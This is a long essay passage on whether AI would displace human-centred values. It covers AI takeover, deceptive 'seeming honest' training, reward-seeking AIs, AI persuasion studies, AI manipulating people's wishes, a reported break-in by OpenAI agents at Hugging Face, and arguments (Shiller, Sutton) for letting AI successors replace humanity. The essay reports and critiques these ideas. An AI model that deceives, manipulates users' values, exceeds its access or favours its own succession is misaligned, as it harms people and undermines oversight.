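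Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. In his view, much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent takes over the universe and optimises it as hard as possible. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from taking over. But he warns that a balance of power among AI systems is not enough if none of them cares about people. A world divided between systems that make staples and systems that make drawing pins might not be much better than a world of paperclips, so those who care about people need enough power to protect them.

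### A system that cares about humans only a little

Humans might not need an AI to care about them very much. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a superintelligence could leave people their sunlight and still use almost all of the Sun's light itself.

Whether an AI that cared only slightly about humans would spend any resources on them depends on how it trades one goal off against another. If its satisfaction rises in direct proportion to the resources it spends on each goal, it will spend everything on whichever goal gives it more satisfaction per unit, and a goal it cares about only slightly will get nothing. Slight concern counts for more if returns diminish. For example, if the satisfaction from each goal rises with the square root of the resources spent on it, an AI that cared a thousandth as much about humans as about its main project would spend about a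 millionth of its resources on them. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times what the Earth receives now.

An AI's slight concern for humans would also have to be for the right thing. A system that wanted humans to exist but didn't care how they lived might keep a few thousand in an enclosure, and one that wanted them to be content might drug them.

An AI's slight concern for humans would be a much better defence against extinction than against the displacement of human-centred values, because even in the best case those values would shape only a tiny fraction of what happened. Someone who mainly wants the people now alive and their descendants to live well on Earth might be satisfied with that outcome, but someone who hoped that human civilisation would flourish across the galaxy would lose nearly everything they had hoped for.

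### Understanding values and being moved by them

AI developers may not have to write down human values. Nobody has written out the complete rules of English, yet language models produce grammatical sentences, and they might learn people's values the same way.

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm thought this too risky, because a system might learn the wrong lesson from its examples. They quote a well-known story, perhaps apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. It seemed to work until somebody realised that all the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that builders must make an AI's goals explicit.

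Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) that today's systems give more reason for hope. They have already learned concepts such as honesty from human writing, so later training can build motives out of those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not give our ancestors the aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene.

An AI could understand a human value without being motivated by it, just as a con artist can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Suppose developers reward an AI for answers that human raters judge to be honest. If it understands both honesty and the raters, it may learn either to be honest or to seem honest. Asking it about ethics won't settle which it has learned, since it could give the same answers either way. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* makes a similar distinction. It says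 that sufficiently advanced systems will probably be able to extend human concepts to new situations as people would, and that the greater concern is whether they will be disposed to.

Learned concepts therefore do much to solve the problem of describing human values to an AI. They help much less with motivating the AI to act on those values, since the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone does not guarantee such motivation.

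### Systems that do not optimise to extremes

An AI's values might not have to match human ones closely if it never pursues them to extremes. Carlsmith grants that a system which optimised extremely hard for long-term outcomes would need exactly the right values, or at least would need to give those values some real weight. But he thinks builders should aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action.

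Carlsmith compares an AI that refuses to resist being switched off to a person who refuses to lie. Before acting, she asks whether the action would be a lie, and if so, doesn't do it. She would refuse to lie today even if that led her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. In the same way, the AI wouldn't need to want the same future as its owners. Its idea of "resisting" could also be slightly odd without causing a disaster, as long as it gave the right answer in the situations that arose. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers are useful even though contrived pictures can fool them.

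Refusals become less reliable as a system gets more capable. An AI that won't lie but still wants to take control may find a way to do so without lying, and a superintelligence would have many ways to choose from. Developers will also want some systems to pursue ambitious long-term goals, and such goals are in tension with the refusals. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability whose opportunities people can still limit. He thinks depending on the refusals of smarter-than-human systems with strange motives would be extremely dangerous.

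He also takes some comfort from how well current models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. He wrote this in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so good behaviour doesn't always carry over.

Developers can also limit how hard a system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove, in their model, that even a goal with very little information about human values can make things better than they were without AI, if the system pursues it with the right amount of restraint. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version or stop its training early. But a restrained system achieves less, so competition gives developers a reason to loosen the restraint.

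Some unwanted goals may also be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. Its developers could give it that score, provided this didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. This works only for desires that have a limit. An AI that wanted its score to rise forever would have the same reason to acquire resources as any other maximiser.

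### Whose values an AI would have to match

There may be no single set of human values for an AI to match. People disagree about values, and many have desires that conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend looking into what people would want under better conditions. The best-known version of this idea is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, introduced in 2004. An AI would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where these wishes agreed. This would leave room for moral progress, because the AI would not be stuck with the opinions people held when it started. It might also reduce disagreement. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine that Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and that their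 desires come closer together when both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists.

In this example, Johnny and Abir would both deny that what they had "learned" was true, so the method needs somebody to decide what counts as knowing more. People might also end up with different values depending on which arguments they heard first. And if value is fragile, a small error in extrapolating values could be as ruinous as a small error in listing them. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves ask how well human values would survive an imperfect extrapolation.

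Another approach is to let different moral views bargain, which doesn't require people to agree and works best when they care about different things. Suppose one group cares mostly about life on Earth, and values control of the Earth at 9 and control of distant space at 1. Another group has the opposite values. If they split everything in half, each gets 5, but if the first group takes the Earth and the second takes space, each gets 9. Such deals are much harder for views that object to something wherever it happens. Someone who thinks all suffering is intolerable can't simply let another group allow it in the next galaxy.

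The result of a bargain also depends on what each party would get without a deal. Suppose two groups are dividing 10 units and would get nothing if they failed to agree. A standard solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of their gains over having no deal, which gives them 5 units each. If one group could take 6 units without a deal, the same rule gives it 8 and the other group 2. Bargaining can therefore preserve unfair advantages. Someone must also decide who takes part, and children, animals and future people can't argue for themselves.

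Builders could also leave the question open by making systems that follow instructions and accept correction, while people go on arguing about values with the systems' help. Carlsmith prefers something like this to handing the world over to a perfectly benevolent machine, an outcome he doesn't regard as clearly ideal. This approach could preserve self-government, but it leaves power with whoever gives the instructions, who might be a company or a dictator.

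| Proposal | What the AI would follow | What the proposal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want after ideal reflection | People's improved wishes largely agree, and builders can choose a sound method of extrapolation and carry it out accurately |
| Bargaining | Terms that different views could accept | Somebody can fairly decide which views take part and what happens if they don't agree |
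| Leaving the question open | Instructions that people can revise | The systems stay open to correction, people keep the power to correct them, and no rival settles the question first |

Leaving open the question of what matters requires the least agreement between the AI's values and human ones, because the AI doesn't need a complete answer. But it still has to understand whose instructions count and what accepting a correction means, and it has to care about getting both right. A mistake about either might do as much harm as leaving boredom out of its values.

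## How human values themselves might change

An AI that follows people's instructions protects only the values they hold at the time. If they come to want different things, it will help them get those, and their earlier values will lose influence even though no machine has overridden anyone. Values have changed a great deal in the past. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher points out that most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to men who owned property. He complains that people who study the future often assume great technological change but little change in values.

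AI might change human values in at least four ways: by persuading people, by becoming part of them, by leaving them nothing useful to do, or by altering their desires to make them easier to satisfy.

### Persuasion and dependence on AI advice

The best evidence that AI can outdo skilled human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 written conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

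| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more and faster. It sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

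In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), about two-fifths of the effect remained after one month. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to AI every day, and these experiments don't show whether the small effects that remain add up.

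People may also absorb an AI's views when it isn't openly arguing with them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences, and found that the writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

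One possible reason is that the assistant influences which topics people think about. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an assistant with a favourable view of social media mostly suggested topics such as global connections, while a critical one suggested topics such as addiction and bullying. A writer might agree with every suggestion she accepts and still produce an essay she would not have written alone.

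Warnings seem to work better when the AI argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT was less successful at changing participants' minds about economic policy when they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

If many people rely on the same few systems, their opinions may also converge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who each gather evidence about some question and share their conclusions with an AI, which combines them and reports back. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

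In this model, the group becomes confident of a false answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 0.2 means giving the other party's evidence a fifth of its claimed weight. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the group fails to find the truth. With trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product is 0.25, and the group finds the truth.

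Real people also check facts and talk to one another, which the model leaves out. Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in records of conversations with ChatGPT. After new versions appeared, they found sudden and lasting falls in the variety of ideas in users' messages, but also some increases. These changes may have occurred because people used the new versions for different tasks. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a related loop, in which a biased AI helps people write to each other and the bias grows as they form opinions together.

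AI persuasion could change human values even if none of the five premises held, provided a company or government decided what the AI promoted. Today's systems are already persuasive enough, and the values they spread would be those of some humans. If AI systems promoted their own values, the argument would depend on the independence premise, because without it a sufficiently intelligent system might promote only good values. It would also depend on the persistence premise, because people would have to keep hearing much the same message for a long time.

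### Changed opinions and changed values

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies, which depend on beliefs about facts as well as on values. Somebody who wants fewer road deaths may oppose a lower speed limit until an AI shows her figures suggesting it would save lives. She then changes her opinion without changing her values. Since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people largely by supplying claims, it probably changed many opinions in this way.

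That is only partly reassuring. If the figures are false, she will support a policy that does nothing for the people she wants to protect. Her values are the same, but they have less influence over what she does.

Changes in people's opinions are also an imperfect guide to changes in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the methods that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most.

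Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to measure something closer to values. They asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating for acts they had first judged harshly had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Of these people, 26 had first judged some acts mildly, and their average rating for those acts had risen from 3.2 to 4.7.

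The study is small, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but ratings for their comparison scenarios started near the middle of the scale, so they would not have shown the effect. The title also overstates what they measured. A participant might judge the manager less harshly after hearing about the pressures on family businesses and still care as much about fairness. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

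Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define values as deep principles that guide people across situations, as opposed to preferences about particular things. By this definition, a change in values would show up in many situations. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Users handed moral judgement over to the AI to a severe degree in fewer than one in a thousand of them. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried more risk, and about 8% of these had at least a moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

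Sharma and colleagues detected nobody who had made a value judgement that conflicted with their own values. They did find people who had sent AI-drafted messages and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But because they relied on such signs of regret, they would have missed people whose values had changed completely, who would have nothing to regret. The evidence so far shows that AI can change opinions and some moral judgements, but it doesn't yet show that AI changes values this deeply.

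### Enhanced and uploaded people

People might also change their values by changing their brains. They could add artificial parts, or upload themselves by having a computer run a detailed copy of their brain. Chalmers expects such people to start with the same basic values as before, but their less basic values might soon differ. Once uploaded, someone who values her own survival would have a new reason to care about electricity supplies and the legal rights of uploads.

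Values might change further once people began to modify themselves. A woman might reduce her need for sleep, then her tendency to get bored at work, and then her homesickness. She could approve of each change and still end up with little in common with the person she was at the start.

The values of a population could shift even if nobody edited anyone's values. Suppose that one upload in a population of a hundred is willing to copy herself, and that she and her copies double in number every year. After seven years there are 128 of her and 99 others, so most of the population holds her values even though nobody has changed their mind.

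This route depends on one half of the persistence premise, that right values may be lost. The independence premise matters much less, because the values come from people. The growth premise mainly affects how fast values change. If only some people enhanced themselves, the control premise would also matter, since people who did not might lose their influence to those who did.

### When machines do everything better

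In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that technology has solved nearly every practical problem and asks what people would do. Losing paid work is the smaller difficulty, since many people would gladly do other things. The larger one is that those things might lose their point too. Someone who exercises to stay healthy would not need to if a pill worked as well, and a parent might learn that a machine could comfort her child better than she could.

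People may keep valuing an activity for a while after it has lost its use. But values depend on people practising and teaching them to last. If machines made every diagnosis, few students would spend ten years learning medicine, and after two generations hardly anyone might remember why doctors had taken pride in their skill.

How far this would go depends on why people value an activity. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still play because they want to play, not just to see good moves. Bostrom suggests that people could set themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some tasks would also still need a particular person. For example, if your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take your place.

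Games may be a poor replacement for being needed, though. A nurse knows that her patients would suffer without her, but a chess player isn't needed in that way. An AI could leave some work to people, as a parent lets a child tie her own shoelaces, but the nurse would know that her patients didn't really depend on her.

This mechanism depends on only part of the growth premise. Machines have to become better than people at nearly everything, but it doesn't matter how quickly. The mechanism doesn't depend on the other four premises. It could operate even if the machines shared human values exactly and obeyed every instruction, and their helpfulness might even make the problem worse.

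### An AI that changes what people want

Chalmers warns that a superintelligence whose goal was to fulfil human values might do so by changing them. Suppose it tries to fulfil the largest possible share of people's wishes. If people have ten wishes and it can grant six, it scores 60%. If it can persuade them to give up the other four, it scores 100% without granting any more wishes.

The builders could tell the AI to follow the wishes people had when it started running. It would then gain nothing by talking people out of those wishes, because they would still count. But it would also keep following them after people had changed their minds for good reasons.

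Builders could instead give the AI the same values as people, so that it cared directly about peace or scientific discovery and not about whether people got what they wanted. It would then have no reason to tamper with anyone's wishes. But Chalmers notes that people and machines might still compete for the things they both value. An AI that valued making discoveries, for example, might leave none for human scientists.

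Of the four mechanisms, this one depends most on the original argument. The growth and control premises matter because the system must be capable enough to reshape people and powerful enough to do it. The danger is an instance of the narrow-target premise, since "fulfil people's wishes" is nearly the right goal. The independence premise matters because a system that worked out for itself that manipulating people was wrong would stop. Persistence would be easier than usual, since people who had come to want what the AI gave them would see nothing to correct.

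### When a change of values is corruption

A change in values can be an improvement even if earlier people would have disliked the result. Three tests might distinguish improvement from corruption: whether people would have endorsed the change beforehand, whether they endorse it afterwards, and how it came about. The table applies these tests to a society that gives up slavery and to one whose rulers secretly drug everyone into contentment.

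| Test | Giving up slavery | Engineered contentment |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement beforehand | Slaveholders mostly say no, enslaved people say yes | Most people probably say no |
| Endorsement afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Manner of the change | Argument, testimony and protest, but also force | Secret interference with people's brains |

Asking people beforehand whether they would accept a change in values gives the wrong answer about abolishing slavery if only the powerful are asked. Asking everyone helps, but a majority could still reject abolition if slaves were a small minority. The test also favours existing beliefs. Danaher observes that earlier generations would probably have found some of our moral beliefs abhorrent, so by this test some of what we regard as progress would count as corruption.

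Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change is a worse test, because both societies would pass it. A drug that makes people content will presumably also make them content with having taken it, and people are more likely to approve of a process the more thoroughly it changes them.

How the change happens is a better test. The drug seems wrong because it would work equally well for any values. The rulers could use it to make people content with slavery. Arguments against slavery, by contrast, drew attention to what enslaved people suffered, and nobody could have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion from the same facts. By this standard, the chatbot that Teng and colleagues used looks suspicious, since it moved people towards strictness or leniency depending on its instructions. Persuasion also looks suspicious when false claims work as well as true ones.

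But abolition in the United States took a war as well as argument, and many slaveholders gave up their slaves without changing their beliefs. We can say that force was justified to end slavery, and that values changed later, as new generations grew up among the freed people and heard their side. That seems right, but it means judging the change partly by its result.

The test also works poorly for a society that openly chooses contentment. If every adult understood the drug, had years to think about it and freely took it, the change would pass all three tests. Anyone who still thinks something valuable has been lost must argue that this contentment is a worse thing to want, which no test of how people came by their values can settle.

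### Whether descendants would become alien anyway

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he sees no reason to expect them to stop. So even without AI, our distant descendants would probably have values we would find alien. He argues that if we accept this in our biological descendants, we have little reason to be horrified by it in machine descendants.

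History supports the first part of this argument, although values may have changed less than they seem to have. Danaher notes that people often keep an abstract value but change their idea of what it requires. For example, they may have always cared about justice and only later decided that it called for progressive taxation. He also says that new technology could change values, citing the prediction that a society with little privacy will stop valuing it. And he imagines people extending their present concerns until they care about robots as much as about each other, in which case humans would have lost their special standing by choosing to share it.

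A common reply to Hanson is that AI would make values change too fast. If a culture changed as much in ten years as it used to in three hundred, someone who lived to eighty would see 2,400 years' worth of change. In the past, parents raised children whose values were mostly familiar, and each generation had decades to notice what it was losing and object. People living through the faster change would have little time to tell a good change from a bad one.

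People also normally have a say in how values change. The young argue with their parents, keep some of what they hear and reject the rest. If machines controlled the change, people who hold today's values might take no part in deciding which values come next.

Both replies are strong for people now alive and their children, but much weaker for the distant future. No Roman had a say in what people would value today, and few of us think this wronged the Romans. Hanson could therefore grant that a sudden change would be bad for those who lived through it, and still deny that its outcome would be especially bad.

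### Lewis's fear of a generation that decides for the rest

C. S. Lewis had nearly the opposite worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He feared that one generation would gain enough power over human nature to choose the values of everyone who came after. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided how those machines would be used. Lewis called the few people who would make this choice the "conditioners".

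In an essay on the book, Carlsmith thinks advanced AI could put some people now alive in roughly this position. Even a worldwide democratic process would involve very few people compared with all those whose values it might shape. Declining to choose wouldn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to give AI systems their values, and their default values may be dangerous.

Lewis accepted that parents and teachers have always shaped the young. He compared good teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, because such teachers pass on a morality that they believe binds them too. He thought the conditioners were more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. For Lewis, the difference depends on an objective morality that binds both teacher and pupil. Without one, he thought, anyone who shapes another person's values is a kind of tyrant.

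Carlsmith objects that this would condemn nearly every parent if no objective morality exists. Parents can't avoid the charge by teaching only what their child would endorse, because a small child has no settled outlook yet. The test of endorsement beforehand has the same problem, since it works only for people who already have values.

He also thinks Lewis confuses altering a person with creating one. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain so that she loves joy instead of paperclips would be an assault. Creating Bob, who loves joy from the start, overrides nobody's wishes, and Bob is glad to exist. Bob's choices can be free even if someone predicted them, because he still deliberates and acts on his own reasons, just as he would if chance had given him the same character.

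Carlsmith admits that this distinction doesn't solve the whole problem. If a generation created people who loved nothing more than serving it, it would have rewired nobody, and the servants would be glad to exist and would act on their own reasons. Anyone who finds this wrong must object either to the servants' values or to their makers' motives, and the second objection is close to Lewis's objection to the poultry-keeper.

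## Whether the displacement of human-centred values would be a loss

Anyone who objects to the contented servants' values has to say which values are worth having, regardless of who holds them. Deciding whether the displacement of human-centred values would be a loss requires the same kind of judgement, because the five premises, even if all true, show only what would happen to the influence of those values. The disaster Chalmers expected was likewise one "relative to our values".

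### Bad for people and bad overall

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of value that a world after the singularity could have. Its agent-relative value is how good it would be for the person judging it and for those she cares about. Its agent-neutral value is how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that such a world comes to exist. For example, a father whose daughter loses a scholarship to a better student has reason to be sad, though he may admit that the result was no worse overall.

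Chalmers thinks the destruction of all sentient life would simply be bad, and the subjugation of humans by machines would be bad at least for humans. He is less sure about replacement, which would plausibly be bad for humans, but he sees a case that it would be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He doesn't endorse this condition, and it is hard to accept because it implies that a brilliant person's life is worth more than an average person's, which few people believe. Defenders of replacement would have a better argument if they appealed to how well the successors' lives would go.

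"Relative to our values" also doesn't mean "bad for us", because many human values are impartial. A woman who wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, might prefer a painless machine civilisation to the present one. The world would be much as she wanted it, even though her values would have no influence there.

To conclude that displacement would be a loss, one must therefore also assume either that a world in which human values had no influence would be worse from a neutral standpoint, or that people may reasonably resist such a world even if it would be no worse.

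### The case for making way

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the case for replacement in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs. A more careful version comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It has roughly five steps:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for happiness.
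2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.
3. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans do.
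5. People should therefore let humanity die out and leave these resources to artificial successors.

Shiller suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last, with artificial descendants to keep the final one company. He rules out force and suicide. He claims only that making way would be "the good and decent thing", not that people would do wrong by staying or that anyone should stop them having children.

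He defends the third step by comparing it with a principle most people accept: nobody should enrich themselves if this lowers the wellbeing of future generations by far more than it raises their own. Suppose a country can either burn all its coal or conserve it. If it burns the coal, the people living there in 200 years will have a wellbeing of 40 on some scale. If it conserves the coal, different people will be born, with a wellbeing of 80. The people at 40 can't complain that the country made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. If burning the coal is still wrong, the reason is apparently that it leads to a lower level of wellbeing. But that is also a reason to prefer successors at 160 to humans at 80.

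Some people think that struggle and failure give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were worth having, and could even create beings with gambling problems. He thinks it very unlikely that humans already suffer exactly the right amount. He also doubts that medicine could perfect humans as easily as engineers could design new minds, and notes that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If humans are valuable because they add to the world's variety, he thinks artificial beings could add more, and a few small human communities could remain.

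Shiller's argument is weakest on what the last humans would lose, which he measures mainly in comfort and company. Many things people care about depend on having successors of a particular kind. Someone who has spent forty years recording a dying language wants people to go on speaking it, and a couple may want grandchildren rather than unrelated successors, however admirable. Even if their old age were pleasant, they would lose what they had worked for. Shiller would presumably attribute some of these wishes to attachment to our own species, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

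His argument also applies only to successors whose character people have chosen well. An intelligence explosion might produce beings that nobody had designed to be happy, or that were not conscious, and his five steps give no reason to make way for them. Someone who accepted the argument would still have to worry about the independence and persistence premises, because a lasting utopia needs successors that keep their good traits.

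Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, starts from the prediction that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he based this on four claims: no authority gives humanity a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He made the same claims in a talk in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

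Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that succession would be good. Death is inevitable too, and few people welcome it for that reason. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out badly, but he has other reasons for optimism. He argues that designed minds are, from "the point of view of the universe", the fourth great stage after stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, and that people shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting this future with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

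Patel answered that kinship is little reason for reassurance, since people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though the Nazis were human. Patel also argued that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had good reason to ask what would come next. Patel suggested treating AI systems as parents treat children, without planning their careers but with some effort to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton wondered whether there are any values that everyone can agree on, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This condition is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his prediction that power will pass to the most intelligent beings whatever people decide, because refusing consent would then make no difference.

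### Whether people may take their own side

Shiller assumes that readers' attachment to their own species is a bias when he asks them to set it aside. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this bias speciesism, and *Science and Speciesism* reports that only a minority of ethicists have explicitly defended it. Bernard Williams (2008) gives the best-known defence in *The Human Prejudice*.

Williams starts from the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things, whether high or low. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans are not important to the universe, but they don't fall short of a cosmic standard either. They can still matter more to one another than other creatures do, and they can act on this without claiming anything about the universe. Williams thinks that critics of speciesism often bring the cosmic point of view back without noticing. If they say that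 rationality or self-awareness matters and being human does not, they have to explain why, and they can't say that those properties are simply better without assuming the point of view they were supposed to have given up.

This objection applies directly to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, but it is much weaker against Shiller. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging as humans, so they need not take a cosmic point of view. Shiller can say that people already care about wellbeing and should care about it consistently.

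Williams also argues that the human prejudice works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. People who send help to a burning building because human beings are inside don't justify this with claims about human intelligence. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objects that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove the human prejudice is innocent. This seems a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's objection. A racist's loyalty to his race would still be wrong even if he gave no false reasons for it, so more is needed to show that loyalty to a species is acceptable.

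Williams tries to show what a complete rejection of that loyalty would involve. He imagines that benevolent aliens arrive who have much more experience of running peaceful societies. They decide that human self-assertion causes instability, and propose to rid people painlessly of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". If the aliens then concluded, fairly and with full information, that this part of the universe would be better without humans, Williams doesn't see how the principled collaborators could be sure their reluctance to agree was not just another prejudice. He thinks the only question then left is "Which side are you on?"

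Williams's aliens resemble a superintelligence more than they resemble any animal. Williams notes that the only question about other animals is how humans should treat them, because no animal can ask for a justification or offer one. A machine might do both, so people who claimed priority over such machines would have to defend that claim to the machines themselves.

Even if loyalty to humanity is legitimate, it presumably has limits. A mother may rescue her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not take a stranger's kidney to keep her child alive. Similarly, people could decline to create their successors without wronging anybody, since those successors would never exist. If conscious machines already existed, it would be harder to justify keeping nearly all the world's resources from them, and much harder to justify destroying them.

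Shiller and Williams disagree less than they first appear to about whether to create successors. Shiller allows that people might do nothing wrong by continuing to exist, and someone who sides with humanity needs little more than that to justify declining to create successors.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky defends human values without appealing to loyalty. He imagines a critic who calls it bigoted to tie the future to the primitive prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things", and who would be happy with a galaxy full of agents unlike us who found great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that the critic likes this picture because he values things such as variety, experience and freedom, and that these values are in human brains as much as any narrower ones. A paperclip maximiser does not want many kinds of mind to flourish, and nothing would bring such a galaxy about unless someone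 who wanted it had influence. We also need a standard to tell an improvement from a mere change, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect every possible mind to share ours.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would accept any successor. But it depends on his claim that value is fragile, and it doesn't refute Shiller, who would choose successors by much the same standards. Ord also seems to value something that successors could share. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes him as loving humanity for "our capacity to flourish" and not for being Homo sapiens. He expects that fulfilling this capacity would probably turn people into something beyond present humanity.

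### Three worlds after humans

Whether replacing humans would be a loss depends on their successors. Suppose humans died out peacefully and left the Earth to machines. The machines might then create one of three worlds.

In the alien world, the machines are conscious and their lives go very well, but they have no families, stories or jokes. They spend centuries arranging magnetic fields into patterns that would mean nothing to a human. In the empty world, machines prove theorems, build telescopes and settle other planets, but none of them is conscious. In the cruel world, the machines closely resemble people. They gossip, fall in love and write good novels, but they also create simpler conscious minds and torment them for entertainment.

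| World | Values that humans hold | Special standing for humans | Values that only human activity can realise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | Happiness and the absence of suffering are satisfied, but many human tastes are not | Lost | Lost |
| Empty | Nobody suffers, but nobody enjoys anything either | Lost | Lost |
| Cruel | Love and art survive, but the relief of suffering does not | Lost, unless the machines count as human | Lost, unless the machines count as human |

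The alien world is hard to assess because it is so unfamiliar. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) complains that stories about advanced AI usually feature either benevolent machines or psychopathic ones, and calls both "anthropocentric stereotypes". He describes instead a mind that no longer draws a metaphysical boundary between itself and the world. In humans, he thinks, this boundary appears as a story about one's past, an agenda for one's future and a fear of one's own extinction. A mind without the boundary might lack these or have them in a very different form.

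Such a mind might have an excellent life, but that life would be difficult to compare with a human one. We often judge someone's life by whether she gets what she wants and achieves what she set out to do. Neither test works well for a being with no agenda for its future. Shiller's conclusion applies only if the successors' lives are significantly better than human ones, and this is harder to establish the stranger the successors are.

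If lives in the alien world turned out better, that world would be good by impartial human standards, and Yudkowsky could welcome it too. It would still be a loss to anyone who valued the special standing of humans or the things only humans can do.
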